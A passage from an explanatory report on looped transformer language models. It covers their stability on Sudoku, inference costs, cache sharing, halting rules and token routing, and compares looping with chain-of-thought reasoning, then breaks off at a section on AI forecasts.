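| 3,744 | 92.4 | 0.8 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 | 0.02 |

InfiLoop shows that a loop can remain stable and even improve slightly over tens of thousands of layer computations. Its gains still shrink, much as we would calculate for a state that is settling. The longest run used almost seven times as much computation as the one before and solved about 0.3 percent more of the puzzles.

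Sudoku suits this method unusually well. Each puzzle in the set has exactly one solution, so the network only has to reach one state and stay there. A scoring rule can also learn to recognize a solution without knowing the answer, because every row, column and box of a correct grid contains each digit once. InfiLoop's median score was 7.25 for correct grids, 2.75 for grids with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for grids with 33.

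On an ARC-AGI puzzle, the output grid alone does not show whether the solver has found the right rule. InfiLoop scored 13.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, better than TRM's 7.8 percent but far below its own Sudoku score. On Maze-Hard, it scored 87.4 percent, barely higher than the 87.0 percent scored by an earlier network that also damps its updates.

When a puzzle has many solutions, training that always demands one particular answer may force the network to abandon another that is just as good. *Proximal Targets* (2026) avoids this by using a conventional Sudoku solver as the teacher. After each pass, the solver completes the puzzle starting from the network's current draft, and its solution becomes the next pass's target. On one puzzle with more than 10,000 solutions, the number of cells the solver would change fell from 54 to 21, then 8, then zero. A correct draft is its own target, so training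 doesn't push the network to change it. The researchers found that the trained network's loop converged because its targets were fixed points, not because each pass brought all states closer together. The method needs a solver that can turn any draft into a correct answer, which exists for Sudoku but not for most questions people ask a language model.

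## What does an extra pass cost in use?

A looped model runs its extra passes every time it answers a user, whether or not they improve the answer. Each extra pass adds arithmetic for every token, lengthens the user's wait and, in the standard design, adds another set of keys and values to the KV cache. Compared with a fixed-depth model of the same effective depth, looping saves only the memory for the weights. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to make each pass use less compute, time or memory, or to run extra passes only where they help.

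### A looped model and its fixed-depth equivalent

The earlier model, with 2 opening, 4 shared and 2 closing layers, has an effective depth of 36 when r = 8. This example assumes that every number takes 2 bytes and that the model's internal state has 2,048 numbers per token, which gives a standard layer about 50 million parameters. Each layer computation then takes about 0.1 billion FLOPs per token and adds a key and a value of 2,048 numbers each to the cache, together about 8 kilobytes. The table compares this model with a 36-layer model of the same width, leaving out the token embeddings.

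| | Looped, 8 layers stored | Fixed-depth, 36 layers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 0.8 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Arithmetic per token | 3.6 billion FLOPs | 3.6 billion FLOPs |
| Layer computations in sequence | 36 | 36 |
| Cache for 4,096 tokens | 1.2 GB | 1.2 GB |

Each extra pass adds to the waiting time because it can't start until the one before has finished. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured this on an H100, a data-center GPU. With few users, each pass through Ouro-1.4B took a little over 5.4 milliseconds, and everything outside the loop took 0.4 milliseconds, so four passes take about 22 milliseconds per token. The GPU spends most of that time loading weights from memory, and it reloads the same weights on every pass.

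Looping saves a large share of the memory on a device that runs one conversation at a time. The looped model in the example needs 2.0 GB for weights and cache, while the fixed-depth model needs 4.8 GB, a difference that could decide whether the model fits on a phone. A server that handles 64 such conversations keeps one copy of the weights but 64 caches. It needs about 78 GB for the looped model and 81 GB for the fixed-depth model, so the saving is only a small share of the total.

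*SanSi* reports that a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters came within 1.8 points of a model with three times as many. The looped model used half the memory but 3.3 times the GPU time.

### Energy and time on small devices

Kolawole, Busoye and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence per Iteration*, ran seven looped models on 47 devices, from microcontrollers to data-center GPUs. They found that every iteration of a model uses the same energy on a given device. If one iteration takes energy e, and a(n) is the share of problems solved after n iterations, then

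energy per correct answer = n × e / a(n).

The device affects only e, so the most efficient number of iterations is the same on every device. The team compared 4, 8 and 16 iterations on two boards for two versions of TRM on Sudoku, and 4 was the most efficient on both boards. An iteration of TRM is one cycle of several scratch updates and one answer update. Time per iteration varied widely, from 4 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX board to 378 on a Raspberry Pi 4. The team calculated that, with one second per puzzle, the same weights would solve 78 percent of Sudokus on the fastest devices and 2 percent on the Raspberry Pi.

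The same team ran Ouro-1.4B on the Jetson. Going from one pass to four lowered the energy per correct answer by about a quarter, because accuracy on GSM8K quadrupled and the answers were a fifth shorter. But they used only 30 questions, and Ouro's single pass is a weak baseline.

Small devices also need converted versions of a model, which often store numbers at lower precision. Of the 280 versions that Kolawole and colleagues built, 94 ran without an error message but computed wrong answers. Looping makes such faults worse because the faulty operation runs on every pass and its errors carry over to the next.

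### Sharing the cache between passes

The cache can take more memory than the weights, even for a single user. With separate entries for each of its four passes, Ouro-1.4B needs about 3.2 GB of cache for 4,096 tokens, while its weights take 2.8 GB.

Huginn can work with a fixed cache budget of k entries per token for each shared layer. Pass i reads and writes entry i mod k, so with a budget of 4 the fifth pass overwrites the first pass's entry. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn scored 5.86 with a budget of 4 on MTBench, a test of conversation graded out of 10, and 5.63 with the full cache. They argue that passes can share entries because the same weights produce the keys and values every time, which makes the entries compatible.

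Ouro also uses the same weights on every pass but behaves very differently. Schwethelm and colleagues tested both models on GSM8K without retraining them.

| Cache entries per shared layer and token | Ouro-1.4B, cache (GiB) | Ouro-1.4B, accuracy (%) | Huginn, cache (GiB) | Huginn, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each pass | 3.00 | 78.1 | 5.48 | 30.9 |
| One for the first pass, one for the rest | 1.50 | 72.4 | 0.97 | 32.8 |
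| One for all passes | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 32.5 |

Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, had found that sharing cache entries between passes barely affected accuracy on GSM8K, which changed by less than 0.3 points when they kept only the last pass's entries while the model wrote its answer. Keeping only the first pass's entries cut accuracy from 78.9 to 18.7 percent. They also reported a loss of more than 10 points when the model shared entries while reading the prompt, which may explain part of the disagreement but not a collapse to 0.2 percent. *LoopKV* (2026) reports that sharing makes Ouro less accurate over long outputs, and proposes a way to compress the cache without retraining.

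A likely reason for the difference is that Huginn's states come close to fixed points and Ouro's do not. With a shared cache, a token on its first pass attends to what earlier tokens computed on their last pass, which does not happen in training. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch fades over later passes if the states converge. Training with varied loop counts encourages convergence, but *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) finds that such training is not always enough. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Parcae, sharing made the states converge to different fixed points and lowered output quality.

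When passes can share a cache, much of the extra memory use goes away. Huang and colleagues trained a model with one opening block, two shared blocks and one closing block, using their learned mix of loop counts. Five passes through the shared blocks would normally require cache space for 12 blocks, but with a shared cache they require space for only 4. The table compares their largest looped model, with 1.6 billion parameters, to fixed-depth models.

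| Model | Blocks stored | Blocks in the cache | GSM8K (%) | Average of seven other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth, 4 blocks | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 51.1 |
| Looped, five passes | 4 | 4 | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| Fixed-depth, 12 blocks | 12 | 12 | 48.8 | 61.5 |

The looped model nearly matched the 12-block model with a third of the cache and parameters outside the embeddings, but it needs just as many layer computations per token.

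Reading a long prompt takes many passes too. The same team trained a small network to predict the state after the last pass, which made reading prompts of about 8,000 tokens up to 1.79 times as fast. But in the largest model, this lowered GSM8K accuracy to 32.9 percent. Reading the prompt without that network, using two passes instead of five, took about as long and scored 33.1 percent.

### Running passes at the same time

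*Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, introduced the parallel design that LoopCoder-v2 uses to reduce the waiting time. The design shifts the states by one token between passes, so all the passes can run at once and the GPU loads their shared weights only once per token.

ByteDance tested the design on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 680 million parameters per token, serving four requests at once.

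| Model | Milliseconds per token | Cache, relative to one pass | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.8 | 1.00 | 34.7 |
| Two passes in sequence | 9.4 | 2.00 | 39.7 |
| Two in parallel | 5.9 | 2.00 | 39.6 |
| Two in parallel, shared cache | 4.8 | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Two in parallel, shared cache and a window of 64 recent tokens | 4.9 | 1.01 | 39.7 |
| Three in parallel, shared cache and window | 5.0 | 1.03 | 40.8 |

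The second pass thus became almost free in time and memory without losing accuracy. A third pass helped slightly here, although it hurt LoopCoder-v2.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) notes that the total number of FLOPs stays the same. The method saves time only when some of the GPU's arithmetic units are idle while it waits for data. With 64 requests at once, two parallel passes with separate caches took 1.5 times as long as one pass. With the shared cache and window, they took 1.04 times as long.

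### Getting more from fewer passes

Arithmetic falls only if the model makes fewer passes. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) presented LoopCD, which uses the difference between an early and a late prediction to improve the late one. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. If z₁ is a token's score after the first pass and z its score after the last, LoopCD uses

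new score = z + ω(z − z₁),

where ω sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that token A goes from 2.0 to 3.0 over the passes, while token B goes from 1.0 to 2.9. Ordinary decoding prefers A. With ω = 0.5, A gets 3.5 and B gets 3.85, so the model now prefers B, whose score was rising faster.

Halving the number of passes in six settings across Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Qwen3 lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests by 0.17 to 1.29 points. Adding LoopCD raised it by 0.75 to 1.29 points, enough to match or beat the ordinary model at full depth in every setting. The reduction in FLOPs ranged from 22.5 to 48.2 percent, depending on how much of the network lay outside the loop. In Huginn, going from 32 passes to 16 cuts the layer computations per token from 132 to 68.

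Because halving the passes did little damage to begin with, these tests mainly show that the later passes added little. The half-depth experiments did not include mathematics with written solutions, where LoopCD brought its largest gains at full depth. It raised the larger Ouro-Thinking model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 61.9 to 73.3 percent at that depth.

### Halting rules

Halving the passes treats all tokens alike, but a halting rule can stop early on some tokens and continue on others. One approach, which goes back to Graves, trains a small output unit to give a probability of stopping after each pass. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total probability of having stopped is 0.1 after the first pass, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 after the second, and 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.6 ≈ 0.75 after the third. Ouro stops when the total reaches a chosen threshold, so a threshold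 of 0.5 would give three passes. *SanSi* reports that Ouro's rule saved 44 percent of passes while matching the accuracy of always running eight.

Stopping probabilities are hard to train. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-1.7B into a looped model and used it to compare several rules for choosing a single depth for each question. The table gives results on 2,400 maths problems.

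| Rule | Average passes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always one pass | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Always two | 2.0 | 54.7 |
| Always eight | 8.0 | 53.6 |
| Graves's method | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Stop when the top prediction has a clear lead | 5.6 | 54.1 |
| Continue if more passes should lower the loss | 2.0 | 56.9 |

Graves's method penalizes extra passes, and here it always stopped after the first. The confidence rule made more passes than it needed. For the last rule, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on training examples at several depths and trained the model to detect when a deeper pass would reduce it. They also required at least two passes, because the model otherwise mostly stopped after one. A perfect rule, which always picked a depth that gave the right answer if there was one, would have scored 61.0 percent. The trained rule achieved about a third of the possible gain over always making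 two passes.

Huginn can stop early without being trained to. After each pass, it compares the new next-token probabilities p with the previous ones q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It stops when the divergence falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. With only two possible tokens, a change from 60 and 40 percent to 61 and 39 gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the model would stop. A change to 62 and 38 gives about 8 × 10⁻⁴, so it would continue.

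If a token stops early, later tokens attend to the last entry it left in the cache. Geiping and colleagues found that the rule lowered Huginn's MTBench score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. *LoopCD* (2026), whose method is separate from Liu and colleagues' method of the same name, reports that early stopping nearly doubled Huginn's speed, from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens per second. Accuracy on GSM8K was 33.7 percent with early stopping and 33.2 percent at full depth.

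### Do the passes go to the right tokens?

A prediction can keep changing without improving. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's state settled slowly at the key words of a question, but settling time poorly predicted how much reasoning the question needed. Token-routing methods try to learn directly which tokens need more passes.

In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a router trained along with the model sets the number of passes for each token. Random assignment averaged 38.7 percent on six tests, while several learned routers averaged between 37.2 and 39.5 percent. Training a router therefore does not guarantee that the passes go to the tokens that benefit from them.

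*Think-at-Hard* (2025) estimates how much routing could help by making a second pass only on tokens that a reference model had predicted wrongly after one pass. This skipped the extra pass on 81 to 88 percent of tokens and raised accuracy by 2.1 percent, because extra passes sometimes turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. In use, there is no way to know which predictions are wrong, so the method needs a router trained to predict which ones are.

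You et al. developed a successor that learns from the effect of each pass. During training, after a token stops, it makes one more pass and checks whether that would have lowered the loss. The table compares it with other versions of Qwen3-1.7B that had the same further training.

| Model | FLOPs per token, relative to one pass | Average of ten benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1.00 | 37.7 |
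| Always two passes | 1.99 | 39.4 |
| Up to two, chosen by token | 1.21 | 40.6 |
| Up to eight, chosen by token | 2.37 | 42.5 |

The model that chose between one and two passes for each token avoided about four fifths of the extra arithmetic and still scored higher than the model that always made two. This is good evidence that it used the second pass mostly on tokens that benefited.

### From saved passes to saved time

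Waiting time falls by a smaller factor than the number of passes. In the model from the worked example, cutting the average from eight passes to four reduces the layer computations only from 36 to 20, because the opening and closing layers still run. The speedup is therefore at most 1.8 times rather than 2. Early stopping also does not reduce the time spent reading the prompt, which accounted for between 4 and 36 percent of GPU time in Schwethelm and colleagues' tests.

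A GPU serving many users processes their tokens as a batch, and when some tokens stop early, the next pass still has to load all the shared weights for the rest. Schwethelm and colleagues solved this problem by filling the free places in the batch with new tokens between passes. A token on its first pass can share a batch with one on its fourth because both need the same weights. An ordinary model can't do this because its layers all have different weights.

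Ouro then produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as with a fixed four passes, close to the maximum its early stops allowed. Huginn, which has half of its stored layers outside the loop, ran 1.30 to 1.37 times as fast, and was fastest when the system left the free places empty. The tests replayed stopping points recorded in advance, so these figures measure speed, not the accuracy of the halting rules.

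How much energy a halting rule saves also depends on what it is compared with. Kolawole and colleagues compared halting with the lowest fixed number of iterations that gave the same accuracy, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the maximum. On Sudoku, halting cut the energy per correct answer by about half, since most solved puzzles needed far fewer iterations than the slowest. But the puzzles TRM failed to solve usually ran to the limit and used the most energy. For HRM on a small Jetson board, halting saved no energy compared with a fixed number of iterations.

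## How does looping compare with chain of thought?

Looping and chain of thought both give a model more computation without adding parameters. In theory, looping needs fewer sequential steps on problems that split into parallel parts, while a chain of thought can run longer and builds up more memory. In experiments, a loop has replaced short written solutions after researchers trained it on such solutions, but looped models trained on ordinary text still do much better when they write out their reasoning.

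### A state that changes and a text that grows

When a model writes a token, it reduces its internal state to one choice from a vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.2 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The state in the earlier example has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 33,000 bits. Much of that capacity may go unused, but one pass can still transfer far more information to the next than a token can.

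However, a token lasts longer than a looped model's intermediate state. Every later step can read the token through attention, while each pass replaces the old state, so anything later passes use must be carried into the new one. Each token also adds a position with its own state, so a model that keeps writing gains memory as well as steps until it fills its context window. A looped model gains only steps, unless it also gets blank tokens, which add positions.

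Chen, whose small looped networks solved graph and logic tasks, points out that a wrong token in a chain of thought commits every later step to the mistake, whereas a later pass through a looped network can still correct a state that leans toward a wrong answer. But reducing the state to a token also removes small numerical errors, as long as the right token still scores highest. Looping skips this step, so small errors in the state can build up over passes.

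The two methods also differ in how much of their computation must run in sequence. In the 8-layer model from earlier, running the shared block eight times instead of once adds 28 layer computations per token, or 2,800 for a 100-token question. Writing 350 tokens of reasoning also adds 2,800, because each token goes through 8 layers. But each pass processes all the question's tokens together, so looping adds only 28 layer computations in sequence, while writing the reasoning adds all 2,800 in sequence because the model generates one token at a time. The cache grows by the same amount either way if the looped model keeps separate entries for every pass.

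Chen's networks need no cache because they read the whole problem at once and generate no text. In a 24-layer model, the cache for 64 written tokens alone took up 2.1 to 3.3 times as much memory as Chen's entire looped core.

### What written steps add to a transformer

A transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that if the model writes t tokens before it answers, it can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

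*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine. The basic idea it gives for such proofs is that each token records what the machine does in one step. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the model adds up all the moves so far to get the position on the tape, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

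The table shows how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it writes for an input of length n.

| Tokens written | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and still not whether a path connects two points in a graph |
| About n | All regular languages, such as running parity |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a graph |
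| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The negative results in the table depend on widely believed conjectures. The positive ones assume idealized attention and a small change to the normalization layers. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem on which a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought tokens helps, but they later showed that a logarithmic number of passes through a looped transformer is enough for both regular languages and graph connectivity.

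*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the gain in terms of circuits. A transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, each giving the output of one gate. Once written, a gate's output becomes an input like any other, at depth zero, so the model needs only a shallow computation for the next gate.

### Fewer steps on parallel problems

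In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) compared the two methods on computation graphs, in which each node computes a value from earlier nodes. A model using chain of thought writes one value at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the number of nodes. A looped model can compute all the nodes at the same depth in one pass, so the number of passes grows with the depth of the graph.

Finding the largest of 1,024 numbers by comparing them in pairs takes 1,023 comparisons, but 512 of them can happen at once in the first round, 256 in the next, and so on for ten rounds. A chain of thought that writes down the result of every comparison needs 1,023 tokens, while a looped model needs about 10 passes. If every operation instead depends on the one before, there are as many rounds as operations, and looping saves no steps.

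To work in parallel, the looped model has to hold many intermediate results at once. Xu and Sato's original theorem assumes that the memory this takes grows no faster than the input. Their later version, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), instead lets the looped model's number of parameters grow with the size of the graph. The chain-of-thought model needs parameters only for the operations at a single node. So in this proof looping saves steps but not parameters, although the usual argument for looping is that it saves parameters.

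Xu and Sato also proved that, if a standard conjecture holds, a looped model can solve some problems in (log n)² passes that a chain of thought cannot solve in (log n)² tokens. One example is deciding whether every worker in a group can get a different job that they are qualified for. The proof relies on the small number of possible short texts. For an input of length n = 1,024, log n is 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, which a shallow circuit can check all at once. Writing log n tokens therefore adds almost no depth, unlike running log n passes. A larger vocabulary allows more texts, but their number still grows only polynomially with n.

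They tested the theory by training small models on four tasks. In "group elements", which Saunshi and colleagues also studied, the model combines a sequence of elements. Edit distance is the smallest total penalty for the edits that change one string into another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 passes | 6 passes | 8 passes | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
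| Group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed fewer iterations, but the models that wrote out their steps were more accurate on graph connectivity and edit distance. On arithmetic and edit distance, the looped models apparently solved problems twice as large, so those two results are harder to interpret.

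The experiment did not give the two networks equal compute. The looped network processes 384 positions to combine 64 group elements in six passes, while the chain-of-thought network processes 96 by reading the elements once and writing 32 tokens. If both networks have the same number of layers, the looped one does about four times as much arithmetic. Xu and Sato defend counting steps because it reflects waiting time. Writing a token leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle, whereas a pass over the whole input keeps them busy.

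### Random choices in the text

Chain of thought has an advantage over looping on some counting problems. A model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so its written steps can carry out an algorithm that relies on chance. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, and only some of the roughly one million settings turn it on. To estimate how many do, the model can write down a few hundred random settings, check each one, and multiply the fraction that turn the lamp on by the total number of settings.

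In Xu and Sato's analysis, the passes of a looped model involve no random choices. They proved that a chain of thought can solve problems that no looped model can solve in a polynomial number of passes, assuming that some counting problems can be approximated efficiently only with randomness. In an experiment, models had to color graphs at random, giving connected points different colors. The chain-of-thought model spread its answers more evenly over the valid colorings than the looped model, which repeatedly produced a small share of them.

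This advantage is probably less fundamental than looping's advantage on parallel problems. Many complexity theorists suspect that efficient deterministic algorithms can do whatever efficient randomized ones can, which would make the theorem's assumption false. Developers can also introduce randomness into a looped model, as Sghaier and colleagues did when they added noise to the Tiny Recursive Model.

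### Exchanging tokens for passes

A model can combine the two methods. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) designed a transformer that can vary how it divides the same computation between passes and tokens. If it makes L passes per token, each token stands for L steps of the machine it imitates. A computation of 12,000 steps takes 12,000 tokens with one pass each, or 3,000 tokens with four passes each. The text and the context window shrink by a factor of L, but the total number of passes stays the same.

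The main difficulty is that on each pass, a token can read only what earlier tokens stored on the same pass, so the design has to put every value in the cache of the pass that will need it. The proof also assumes that the cache starts with the right contents, and it limits how fast L can grow relative to the memory the computation uses.

Zhou and Lu ran no experiments, but they suspect such a model would be hard to train. Ordinary training gives direct feedback only on the written tokens, so with L = 4, three of every four steps would get none.

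### Huginn without its written steps

Huginn seems to do very little multi-step reasoning within its passes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GSM8K with instructions to give only the final answer. It solved 3.1 percent of the problems with 4 passes and 4.9 percent with 32, and increasing the passes further, up to 256, did not help. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 24.9 percent under strict scoring and 38.1 percent under flexible scoring.

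The comparison did not hold computation equal, but a shortage of computation can't explain the difference. With 256 passes, Huginn performs 1,028 layer computations per token, or 514,000 to read a 500-token prompt. Lu and colleagues list 64 passes for the version that wrote its reasoning, or 260 layer computations per token. Reading the same prompt and writing a 150-token solution would take that version 169,000 layer computations, about a third as many.

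The team also looked for intermediate results in Huginn's state. They used questions with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model that works step by step should reach 6 before 7. With 16 passes, Huginn answered only 19 percent of these questions correctly. For 67 questions that it had answered correctly, the researchers converted the state after each pass into a ranking of possible tokens. The intermediate and final results rose in the ranking together in the early passes, and the final result usually ranked higher.

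Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss steps the state stores in another form. Looped models can work step by step, as one did in the ring task of Sesodia and colleagues, but that model had trained on the task itself. Training on ordinary text doesn't seem to have taught Huginn to work through arithmetic step by step.

### A loop trained on written solutions

A loop can do much better if it learns from written steps. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) presented a method called LOTUS in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. It adds 150 blank positions after the question, 25 for each of six solution steps. The whole model then runs over these positions six times, feeding its output back in along with the original blank input. During training, the final state at each position has to predict the matching token of a written solution. In use,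 the model generates only the answer.

The team applied LOTUS to three existing language models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on 385,000 maths problems, with and without written steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Answer only | Written steps | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
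| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

With the largest model, LOTUS came within 1.5 points of the accuracy of written reasoning and cut reasoning time from 339 to 133 milliseconds per question. The written steps in this test were short mathematical expressions. When the steps were full sentences, LOTUS cut the time from 964 to 141 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy (68.1 percent, compared with 68.4 for written steps).

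Fan and colleagues measured time and did not match FLOPs. LOTUS makes six passes over 150 positions, which amounts to 900 single-token runs through the network, while a written solution that fits into those positions needs at most 150. LOTUS is still faster because it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Going from 150 to 300 positions added only 8 milliseconds. The team timed one question at a time, and the advantage would probably shrink on a server already busy with many users.

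LOTUS also depends on written solutions for its training. When trained only on final answers, the largest model scored 63.3 percent instead of 70.0. The number of passes mattered even more. A version trained with four passes scored 52.6 percent, and one trained with two scored 14.6 percent. Adding a seventh pass to the six-pass model lowered its score slightly, to 69.3 percent. About 99 percent of these problems take six steps or fewer, so we can't tell from these results whether a loop could replace the thousands of tokens that models write on harder problems.

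### Extra positions that carry the whole state

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) describes a design that combines features of both methods. It inserts a "thought token" after each ordinary token. Instead of a word, the thought token takes the model's final state from the previous position as its input, and it goes through the same layers as any other token. The resulting state then feeds into the next ordinary token. The model thus keeps its whole state, as in a loop, and also leaves an entry in the cache that later tokens can read, as in chain of thought.

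The team compared this design with a two-pass looped model and an ordinary model with twice as many layers. All three do the same number of layer computations per ordinary token at inference, and the team matched their training FLOPs. The table gives bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

| Model | Smallest training budget | Largest training budget |
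|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, twice the layers | 0.769 | 0.717 |
| Looped, two passes | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| One thought token | 0.783 | 0.718 |

The thought-token model was worst at the smallest budget, but it overtook the looped model as the budget grew and almost caught up with the ordinary one. It had about 46 percent fewer parameters than the ordinary model and used half as much training text.

Much of the thought-token model's success comes from the link that carries the state into the next ordinary token. Without the link, a model trained on the smallest amount of data needed 0.792 bits per byte instead of 0.783. The ordinary model in the table lacks this link. When the researchers added it to a model with twice the layers, that model beat the thought-token model at every amount of training data, and its lead grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte as the data increased.

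Thought tokens can also lead to overthinking, where adding more of them makes predictions worse. A model trained with up to two thought tokens per ordinary token scored 0.776 bits per byte with two, 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four (lower is better). The experiments measured only text prediction, so the same ranking may not hold on reasoning tasks.

### Do extra passes shorten the written reasoning?

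If a pass could replace a written step, a looped model should need to write less, but there is little direct evidence that looped models do. In Kolawole and colleagues' small test, Ouro's answers became somewhat shorter with more passes. However, running a looped model beyond its trained depth can make its answers longer, as happened in the Altum study.

LoopCoder-v2 shows that a looped model can still gain a lot from chain of thought. Yang and colleagues trained a second version of their two-pass coding model to write out its reasoning before answering. This version scored 62.3 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, up from 35.4 without the written reasoning. The second pass had added 8 points on the same benchmark. On four other coding benchmarks, writing out the reasoning added 2.7 to 6.6 points.

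Yang and colleagues conclude that combining looping with chain of thought improves results by more than the sum of their separate gains. They state that written reasoning did not help the model without looping, but their comparison includes no scores for a single-pass model that writes its reasoning. They also did not match compute or report how long the written reasoning was. Their result shows that written reasoning still helped the looped model, but the claim about a larger combined gain needs more evidence.

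Huginn needed both looping and chain of thought on GSM8K, and solved few or no problems with either one alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that chain of thought divides a problem into steps and that repeated passes improve the model's work on each step. This would explain why neither method replaces the other, although Huginn fails with one pass partly because of how it was trained.

A better test would be to train a looped model and a fixed-depth model on the same written solutions, then count how many tokens each generates to reach the same accuracy.

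### A small model that thinks longer or a larger one

Researchers compared extra test-time compute with extra parameters before looped language models were large enough to include. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a small model produce several answers to a maths problem or revise earlier ones. On problems that the small model could already solve some of the time, this could beat a model about 14 times larger at equal FLOPs. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped little, and using the compute for more training worked better. The better choice also depended on how much a model would be used, because training uses compute once, while extra attempts use it on every question.

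In the LOTUS experiments, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, solved 42.7 percent of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama solved 38.3 percent when it answered directly. Writing 100 tokens with GPT-2 takes about as much arithmetic as processing four tokens with the larger model. With LOTUS, GPT-2 beat Llama's direct answers by an even wider margin. But both models had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, and Llama was far ahead again when it also wrote out its steps.

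*SanSi* compares its looped model with Qwen3.5-4B, a fixed-depth model about three times its size, on puzzles with chains of statements about who is lying and puzzles about tracking objects as they swap places. After two of its eight passes, the looped model was more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles of the lengths used in training, by 13.7 points on the liar puzzles and 6.2 points on the swap puzzles.

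After training for about as long as SanSi had, Qwen3.5-4B improved to 80.5 percent on liar chains of familiar lengths. On longer chains, it got 51.5 percent, little better than guessing, while the looped model got 72.6 percent. These puzzles require almost no stored facts, which favors looping.

### When more text stops helping

Written reasoning can contain a lot of unnecessary text. *SEER* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten the reasoning that several models wrote for two sets of programming problems, keeping only the main steps. For most of the models, fewer than 10 percent of the tokens remained. This suggests that a reader could follow the solution from a much shorter text, but it doesn't show that the model could have found it without the rest, which may include attempts it had to try and reject.

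Models that write long reasoning can also get stuck repeating the same passage. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that in the Qwen and Phi-4 families, reasoning models often did this, while the ordinary versions of the same models seldom did. A Phi-4 model with some extra reinforcement learning was about as likely to repeat itself as the version without it. The paper suggests that models learn to repeat themselves from training texts that often restate a point or go back over earlier steps.

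Revising an answer in text, like running an extra pass, can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The revision model of Snell, Lee and colleagues sometimes did this, so they chose among its attempts by majority vote or with a separate model trained to judge answers, rather than always using the last one. Choosing well requires some way to recognize a correct answer, and Sghaier and colleagues found with mazes that looped networks can also lack this.

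## What does this mean for AI forecasts?

Before September 2026, the looped models that outsiders knew of were small or experimental, and forecasters could mostly ignore them. Then a news report revealed that OpenAI had built a loop into GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. OpenAI's replies did not show how much the loop contributes, but forecasters can still work out what a gain of a given size would be worth.

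### What OpenAI has said about Astra

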